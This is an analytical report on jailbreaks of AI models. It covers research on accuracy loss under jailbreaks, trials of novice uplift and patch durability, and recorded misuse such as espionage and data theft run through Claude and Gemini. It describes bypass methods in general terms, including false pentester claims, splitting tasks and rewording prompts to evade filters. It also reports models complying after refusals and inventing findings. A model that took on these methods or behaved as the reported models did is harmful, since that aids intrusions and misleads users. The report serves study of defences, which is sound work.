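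Nikolić and colleagues tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused most of them. Two rewriting attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, which would be almost perfect if success were measured by compliance alone. But its accuracy under attack was up to 26% lower than on problems reworded to mention unicorns and other harmless oddities.

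If jailbreaks always made models much less accurate, developers could count that loss as an extra safeguard. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss was no smaller in larger Llama models, which suggested that it might persist as models improve. But Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that more capable Claude models lost less accuracy. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced outside testers, on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the longest reasoning allowed, lost 7.7%.

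The choice of attacks may explain some of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and a model that can decode the cipher recovers the original question. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. When another model rewrites a question, it may lose or distort something that even a very capable model can't restore. This is only a partial explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting models not to change the question itself.

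Stronger models still lost some accuracy on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least. Zhu and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that small errors add up over many steps. This is arithmetically plausible, since a jailbreak that cuts the chance of getting each step right by 7.7% would cut the chance of getting ten steps right by 55%.

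In a preliminary test on a longer biology task, a few of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with everything. But GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost all its ability when OpenAI jailbroke it and tested it on software vulnerabilities. The performance loss on long tasks seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak and the task.

Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the best attack in the study. The attack uses an automated search to find text that gets a request past a classifier, without changing the request itself. On 25 harmful biology requests, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Those percentages overstate the danger if the model refused any of the requests, because a classifier should let refusals through.

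Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's performance after a jailbreak, when they argue that a model is safe. Their evidence covers only one company's models and harmless questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past current classifiers. Still, the recommendation is more credible because it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that its own models are safe. The tax now mainly affects people who copy clumsy methods or use weaker models, and a skilled attacker can avoid most of it.

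### What people achieved with the models' help

A correct answer helps an attacker only if the attacker can use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other had the internet with all known AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the first group had roughly the help that a successful jailbreak would give, without the loss in answer quality that jailbreaking can cause.

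Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks.

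| Outcome | With language models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the main result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it by a factor of 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

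After seeing the results, they therefore did a further analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. The group with models also got further on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. So the models probably helped a little, and a very large effect on novices in this setting looks unlikely.

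The session records suggest why the effect was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to choose the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

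Novices did much better with models when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted, though the experts had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

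The models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices missed some of the help the models could give. In the laboratory, people also had to carry out the advice by hand, and could fail even if the advice was good. The contrast between 4.16 and 1.4 is a strong reason not to treat a score on written questions as a measure of what someone could build. It is less reassuring about tasks done entirely on a computer, such as writing malware, although neither experiment tested those.

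Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Many of the questions would interest an ordinary biology student too, but a jailbreak can't add much when the model already answers without one.

Both experiments used models from 2025 and people with little training, so their results may not apply to later models or expert attackers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task at which the models in the trial often failed. An expert can also spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sped up the work of trained researchers. But an expert also needs less help. The trial also supplied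 a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### Compared with what

The uplift from a jailbreak depends on what other tools the attacker could use, so a test that leaves those tools out can't measure it. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A jailbreak could get a perfect score on these questions and save the attacker at most an hour on each.

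The right comparison depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. Hong and Zhang compared language models with the internet alone, a sensible way to estimate what AI as a whole adds. Someone who wants to know what one jailbreak adds should compare the jailbroken model with the same model under its normal safeguards, and with open-weight models whose refusals anyone can remove. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it checked the Amazon researchers' finding against less capable models.

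The answer changes as the other tools improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has the following chances of completing some harmful project:

| Best tool available to the attacker | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | 5% |
| Altered open-weight model | 6% | 12% |
| Jailbroken leading model from this year | 12% | 12% |
| What the jailbreak adds to the best alternative | 6 points | 0 points |

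A jailbreak might work equally well this year and next, but if by next year anyone can download a model that gives the same help, fixing the jailbreak would then prevent almost no harm. Attackers who can find a jailbreak would be as dangerous as before, and people who can't would have become just as dangerous. A finding that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new is therefore a good reason to spend less effort on it, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

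Developers could also misuse the comparison, even unintentionally. If each company compares its new model only with its rivals' latest ones, every release may appear to add only a percentage point or two to an attacker's chance of success, while that chance climbs from 5% to 12%. Comparing each model with the internet alone as well would reveal the increase. The uplift can also rise again when a company releases a more capable model and an old technique still works on it, because the technique then gives access to abilities that no other tool offers.

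Even an internet-only baseline is becoming artificial. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that now appear above search results, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

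## Which jailbreaks become public and what happens after a patch

Publicly reported jailbreaks are a biased sample of all jailbreaks. Someone who gets a chatbot to write insults can post a screenshot within minutes, at little risk. Someone who gets it to help with a biological weapon has good reason to tell the developer privately, or, if they are a criminal, to tell nobody. People also rarely post failed attempts.

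Users quickly post easy jailbreaks on lightly guarded subjects, while Davies and his team report their attacks to the developers. The public therefore sees many jailbreaks that took ten minutes to find and few that took five hours.

A post can also understate what a jailbreak would do for a more careful user. Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of telling a jailbroken model how to work through a question. None was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak, and using only one would have understated the model's ability by several percentage points for most of the jailbreaks.

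Screenshots about lightly guarded subjects make the safeguards that matter most look weaker than they are, while unreported jailbreaks make them look stronger. Because these biases are opposite, a reader can't correct for both by taking every post a little less seriously.

### Jailbreaks that attackers may be saving

Each use of a jailbreak gives the developer another chance to discover it, so an attacker with a good one may prefer to wait for a model more worth attacking. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this waiting could lead people to overestimate today's safeguards, and describes the attacker's choice with a small mathematical model.

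The attacker waits Δ months before using the jailbreak. The chance that it still works halves every *h* months (its half-life), because the developer may improve its classifiers, somebody else may report the same method, or the method may fail on later models. Meanwhile the models' capabilities double every *τ* months, and the post assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Relative to using it now, the expected value of waiting is

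$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

and the delay that maximises it is

$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The post sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. With that value, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, if using it now is worth 1 |
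|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | none | – | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The post concludes that attackers might hold a jailbreak for months or years. This conclusion depends heavily on the half-life of secret jailbreaks, for which the post has no measurement. For comparison, it cites an estimate that secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years (the last row of the table). Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, since developers replace their models every few months.

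With a half-life of six months, waiting raises the expected value by only a fifth and brings a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. An attacker who wants money soon would not wait. The model also assumes that the attacker acts at a single moment. If a few careful uses hardly raise the risk of discovery, the attacker can profit now and again later. The post partly allows for this by suggesting that some groups may limit their use of their best methods rather than withhold them entirely.

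The post explicitly assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards when they discover an attack. It says some very well-funded groups are "reasonably likely" to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no known case. Its second argument, which seems more convincing, doesn't depend on stockpiling. Many skilled people, such as professional hackers, may not have bothered with jailbreaks because the models weren't useful enough to them. Once the models are useful enough, attacks could improve quickly.

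Testers could measure the half-life directly by keeping a few jailbreaks secret and trying them on every new release, although this would leave flaws unreported for a while. Developers could also search their logs for signs of hoarding. An attacker who saves a jailbreak still has to check that it works, so the logs should show a few isolated successes, then months without use, then heavy use once a more capable model comes out. If no account had tried the method before that release, the heavy use more likely came from newcomers.

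### A year of shared prompts

Researchers know much more about the jailbreaks that people did share. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from between December 2022 and December 2023, which users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in two open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, though some later accounts give 15,140 as the number of jailbreaks. The researchers identified the jailbreaks mainly from users' own labels. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

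Most people who shared jailbreaks were apparently amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and one of them shared 36 in 250 days.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similar wording. Nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups circulated for an average of 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts. The researchers suspect that effective prompts spread and attracted variants while the others disappeared, which would be another reason successful jailbreaks are over-represented in the public record. They also saw Discord users ask each other not to share prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. This is evidence that people keep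 jailbreaks quiet, but not that they save them for better models.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred its models from answering. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time when given the prompts, but it also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those about political lobbying. The jailbreaks had a much larger effect on questions about illegal activity, where the answer rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% on average, and to 100% with the best prompt.

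Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. That is how long people could find it, which isn't the same as how long it worked. To measure the latter, Shen and colleagues tried the prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
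| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts kept working for months, and then most failed at once. Treated as steady decay, the fall from March to November gives a half-life of about three months, which is almost exactly the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile in the blog post's model. The comparison is rough, because an average success rate is not the chance that one jailbreak survives, and because a secret jailbreak should outlast one that thousands of people have read.

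In the column without jailbreaks, the November version answered forbidden questions as often as before. But it usually refused when users added a known jailbreak, and it even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was inside a jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard. The model seems to have reacted to the wording of the jailbreak rather than to any harm in the question, much as Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse harmless role-play.

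A safeguard of that kind is easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues added typos to 10% of the words, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to outperform the original prompt.

### Old methods on new models

A patch can stop an instance (one prompt and its close copies) or a whole class of attacks that work the same way. A developer can patch a jailbreak by blocking a pattern of text, updating a classifier or retraining the model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so refusal training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). Developers can update a separate classifier much more often.

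Some classes of jailbreak also include many more prompts than others. Xu and colleagues rated published methods by how many different prompts each can produce for one harmful request. They put the unrestricted-character prompts of 2023 at fewer than ten, and all six methods in which a second language model writes the prompts at more than 100. A simple filter can cover ten variants, but not an attack that produces new wording every time.

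The prompts that people copied in 2023 are nearly useless against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a method from the same year for writing new ones still works. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) includes almost 47,000 attempts per model with fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates. These succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). The 2023 method, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt and follows up the most promising versions, worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5, usually after only one or two rounds of rewriting.

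A later model can also be weaker against a method that an earlier one resisted. Franco tried a third type of attack, which rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without using the model's answer to refine it. It worked on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, 0.4% of those to Fable 5 and 7.6% of those to the newer Fable 5.1. The attacking model also changed between rounds, which may explain some of the increase.

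In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. Newer models generally resisted the methods better, most clearly in comparisons between models in the same family. Several methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods rewrite or split up the harmful question, and the model sometimes answered a different question from the original. Earlier judges had counted such answers as successes.

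Anyone who compared an old paper's success rate with a new rerun's would therefore mistake some of this correction for the effect of patches. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns of the same kind of mistake. Reruns are most informative when they use the same judge and the same attacker for every model.

Whether a technique still works also depends on which company made the model. The public techniques that Timm and colleagues collected broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newest Claude and GPT models or even the earlier Opus 4.8.

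### Learning from one example

Developers who can't prevent new jailbreaks might still block each one soon after it appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the defender has seen very few examples. They used six published attack strategies against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each guarded by a classifier that checked the user's input.

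First they gave the defender one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, covering a range of other harmful requests, and the defender used these to update the safeguard. Peng and colleagues then attacked again with the same strategies and with variants the defender had not seen. A variant might use a different encoding or more made-up examples of compliance.

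In a comparison of five ways to update the safeguard, retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and 93.6% for unseen variants. Blocking text patterns written by a language model worked nearly as well against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect against the variants. The patterns mostly fixed specific instances, while the classifier had learned something about the class of attack.

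Across both sets of attacks, the classifier let through about 12% when retrained on only the original examples and about 1.3% when retrained with the full 1,000 generated prompts per strategy. It refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

This is good evidence that a classifier can learn more than the exact prompt it has seen. But Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and nobody studied the updated classifier to try to beat it. They warn that attackers who know how the defense works may be able to exploit its weaknesses.

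Rapid response also requires somebody to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the user received it, but by then it is too late if a single answer can do serious damage. If an attacker saves a jailbreak for later, the developer has no example to learn from until the attacker uses it.

Piet and colleagues studied the effect of repeated updates over a longer period. They put together 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, partly from a relabelled version of Shen's collection. A detector they trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on its own earlier decisions, without new human labels. Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% when the threshold was set to wrongly flag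 one harmless request in 1,000.

The weekly updates worked because widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly. The updates would not have been enough against a completely new kind of attack, so Piet and colleagues also built a second check. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the question, attaches it to other harmful questions and tests whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, even with a threshold that allowed ten times as many false alarms, but it caught some new types that the first detector had missed. As in Peng's experiment, the attackers weren't trying to get past the specific detector.

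### Attacks designed against a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose attack software.

The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the most promising of four attack methods for each defence. Three were automated. One used the model's internal calculations to adjust the text, one trained another model to write better attacks, and one repeatedly changed the most successful prompts. Each tests some prompts, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next ones. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 people.

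| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt (3 defences) | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks (3) | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter (4) | over 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know (2) | 95% on one; over 80% accuracy at the attacker's chosen task on the other |

The second row is the most relevant to patches. One of these defences had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect a model against new ones. In image recognition, where researchers have studied the problem for longer, training helped only when they kept generating new attacks against the current model, and it protected the model only against those kinds of attack.

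On a selection of tasks that both attempted, the automated search succeeded on 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

These results don't mean that attackers can easily break every deployed model. Only two of the 12 defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, and most of the others targeted prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their software also had access to each filter's confidence score, which most outsiders can't see. They still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

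Peng's results look much more encouraging than Nasr's, but the attackers were different. A retrained classifier should stop most people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, including many who alter it a little. It probably won't stop a skilled attacker who keeps testing new prompts against it. A figure such as the 99% block rate of Fable 5's new classifier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attackers had a chance to adapt.

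### Whether past patches predict the next break

A history of patched jailbreaks suggests that somebody will break the next model too. That prediction is of little use, because Davies's team has broken every model it has tested, whatever the developer's history. We would rather know how long the next break will take and whether it will lead to harm.

The number of patches is a poor guide to how strong a developer's safeguards are. A developer with a long list of patches may have weak safeguards, or it may look harder for jailbreaks and pay outsiders to report them. The kind of patch is probably more informative. If a developer has only blocked known wordings, small changes to the wording will probably defeat the fix, as they did with GPT-3.5 in 2023. A classifier that also stops unseen variants should last longer, at least against people who copy published jailbreaks. It is less clear how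 long it would last against skilled attackers, since Davies reports that his team has responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks.

The history of patches is even less useful for predicting harm. A patch can prevent later uses of a jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether anyone had already used the jailbreak to hurt someone. Shen, Peng, Piet and Nasr all measured whether attacks worked or whether a detector caught them, and none of them tracked what attackers did with the answers.

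A better study would start with a register of jailbreaks, including those that testers report in confidence. The register would record when someone found each jailbreak, how much work that took, and when and how the developer fixed it. Testers would then try each jailbreak and an adapted version of it on every new release. After a few years, researchers could check whether a developer's record predicts the time to its next jailbreak better than the average for all developers does. To learn about harm, they would also have to match the jailbreaks with confirmed cases of misuse.

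Nobody appears to have published such a study, though existing work covers parts of it. Shen and colleagues followed shared prompts across three versions of one model, and Piet and colleagues followed detection for ten months. The AI Security Institute's repeated attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to measuring the time between a patch and the next break, but they covered only one model, and the testers had inside information. Matching jailbreaks with misuse would be even harder because only the developers have the necessary usage logs.

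## Jailbreaks in recorded misuse

Because developers hold the usage logs, much of the public record of misuse consists of threat reports, in which a developer or security company describes attackers it has caught. These reports show that some attackers do harm with jailbreaks, but they are much less useful for judging how often this happens.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-known case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed in mid-September 2025 that the group was using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to break into networks. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic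 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group had to get past Claude's refusals, so its members claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Neither method was new, and role-play was already common in the prompts people shared in 2023. People can also lie about their job without copying a published jailbreak.

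Claude mostly contributed labour. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The group relied mainly on existing open-source hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

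Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted the account when it came out. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other defenders could look for in their own records. The figure of 80% to 90% for Claude's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the true share was lower if the attackers did other work elsewhere. A company that sells an AI model may benefit from a dramatic story about its abilities, but Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards had failed. The report of the intrusions seems fairly credible, but the percentage seems less reliable.

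### Criminals who persuaded a model to help

A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro told Google's Gemini a similar lie, posing as an authorised penetration tester, someone a company pays to attack its systems. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes logs that the security company TrendAI collected from more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026. With Gemini's help, he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and got into its database. According to TrendAI, Gemini did all the coding and 90% of the debugging. When security software began blocking his connections to the infected computers, Gemini set up a replacement server in six minutes.

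He also ran a Telegram channel with more than 17,000 members, where he posed as an American military veteran. TechRadar's *A Russian hacker tricked a 17,000-strong MAGA Telegram channel* reports that he stole administrator logins for 29 websites and the contents of at least one cryptocurrency wallet. The article claims that he used a jailbroken Gemini for five years, which can't be right, because the channel dates from 2021 but Google released Gemini only in December 2023. Gemini clearly saved him work, but a skilled criminal could probably have controlled eight computers without it.

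In early 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported a much larger theft, in which hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026), Claude refused at first, and the hackers needed more than 1,000 prompts to convince it that they had permission to test the systems. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes press coverage saying that Claude then executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic confirmed that it had banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said its own models had refused other requests from the same attackers.

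This case best supports the view that jailbreaks matter, because Claude refused, the attackers kept trying until it complied, and a serious theft followed. The scale of the theft is less certain. Gambit counted 195 million stolen identities, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or old records. No one knows whether the attackers would have managed the theft with a different model.

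In those three cases the attackers seem to have found their own way past the refusals. A hacker called Trim published his methods before selling a tool based on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, which covers research by the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March he posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum describing six ways past the safeguards of Claude Opus, and by 21 June he was selling a hacking tool built around them. He had paid an unofficial reseller $4 for access to Claude. A published jailbreak can therefore reach buyers who could not have found one themselves, although the fact that a tool is on sale does not show that anyone has been harmed.

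IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a similar progression from hobby to crime. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

The evidence about Boko Haram, an armed jihadist movement in Nigeria, comes from interviews rather than logs. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to improve explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

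The models sometimes refused. Former members said that foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Reportedly, 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both of the movement's factions set up units that managed accounts and queried the models for others. If a model still refused, they could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts.

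The commanders didn't need a jailbreak for every question. ADF Magazine reports that they asked AI how their motorcycles could jump the trenches around military bases, which a stunt rider could easily ask too. Models don't always refuse openly dangerous questions either. In tests by Tech Against Terrorism, described in New York Times passages that skybrian reposted, models fully refused only 57% of prompts. They declined about 80% of those about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

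It is hard to tell how much the models added. One former member said the group had learned from AI which chemicals would make its bombs more powerful. Another said they had learned from it to send 20 fighters where they would once have sent 200. Juelich did not measure these gains or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Foreign jihadists have also long brought weapons skills and battlefield tactics to such groups, so more powerful bombs could be due to these trainers rather than the chatbot. We also can't tell from the interviews whether the same tricks would work on current models.

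AI Frontiers cites the training as a reason to fix jailbreak reporting urgently. The study is good evidence that an organised terrorist group treated refusals as an obstacle it could train people to overcome, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks made the group deadlier. The analysts and American officials quoted by The New York Times thought AI was unlikely to transform terrorism overnight, because terrorist groups tend to adopt technology cautiously.

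### Cases from the second half of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A few of them show how differently the safeguards responded:

| What the users were doing | How the safeguards responded | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Building spyware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the user split up the work | Spyware and phishing tools; Anthropic saw no live attacks run through Claude |
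| Writing guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but missed some when the users hid the purpose | A test launch that apparently failed |
| Building surveillance tools for Iranian security agencies | Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but not many of the requests for software | Tools that others used to track Iranians |
| Running fake profiles on dating apps | Almost none, because the instructions looked like ordinary role-play | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
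| Redesigning toxins in a state research programme | Mostly none, because the classifier targets known biological weapons | No harm reported; Anthropic does not claim the researcher intended any |

Splitting a project into separate requests and hiding its purpose is also a jailbreak. Each request looks like routine programming, and only someone who sees the whole series can tell what it is for. Public posts probably heavily under-represent this kind of jailbreak, because a screenshot of it would look unremarkable.

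The most damaging cases in the September report are break-ins, and in describing them Anthropic writes far more about stolen passwords and unpatched software than about jailbreaks. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

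The Associated Press (carried by WDBO) and CyberScoop covered these cases, but their coverage isn't independent confirmation. The Russian case has some outside support because Microsoft published its own report in July on how the group attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi. That report helps confirm the attack, but not how much of it Claude did.

In November, Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, reported a campaign it called Operation Snowball. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian news report, says that Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, found a jailbroken DeepSeek model on a suspicious server. Somebody had given the model a 78,000-character jailbreak prompt, and it refused nothing in more than 70 sessions over two weeks. It broke into a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated companies and gained access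 to millions of medical records. Pham thinks the operator could not have done as much in that time without a team. The account depends on Malbear's analysis, and Malbear has not named the telecoms provider.

### Attackers who need no jailbreak

Many attackers can avoid safeguards rather than break them. DeepSeek's Flash models are open-weight, so the attacker in Operation Snowball could have used a copy that had its refusals removed instead of a long prompt.

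Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia examined leaked source code from a service sold as WormGPT, an AI for hackers. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model available for free, and that about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid subscriptions. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, the service instructed the model to act as an unrestricted AI, and the model mostly paraphrased public articles about security. The advertised ability to write viruses that change their own code didn't exist. An attacker can therefore have a model that doesn't refuse requests and still get very little from it. That may change, since the researchers estimate that open-weight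 models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months.

Other attackers switch to a different company's model. FAR.AI expected anyone who was refused to do this, and Anthropic found a service that did it automatically. The service gave covert access to Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate, and its developer added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

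Attackers also steal access. ShinyHunters affiliates took API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service, from companies they had broken into and used the keys to run further attacks. This gave them free computing and made their activity look like the victim's. A stolen key lets an attacker avoid account bans and identity checks, but the model can still refuse the attacker's requests.

### The missing denominator

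Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. To turn this into a rate, we would need to know how many people tried to misuse Claude, including those it refused and those nobody noticed. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Two linked Iranian units used 16 accounts, while one account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. More bans next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

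Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Because Anthropic selected these cases, counting how many involved jailbreaks doesn't show how often attackers in general use them.

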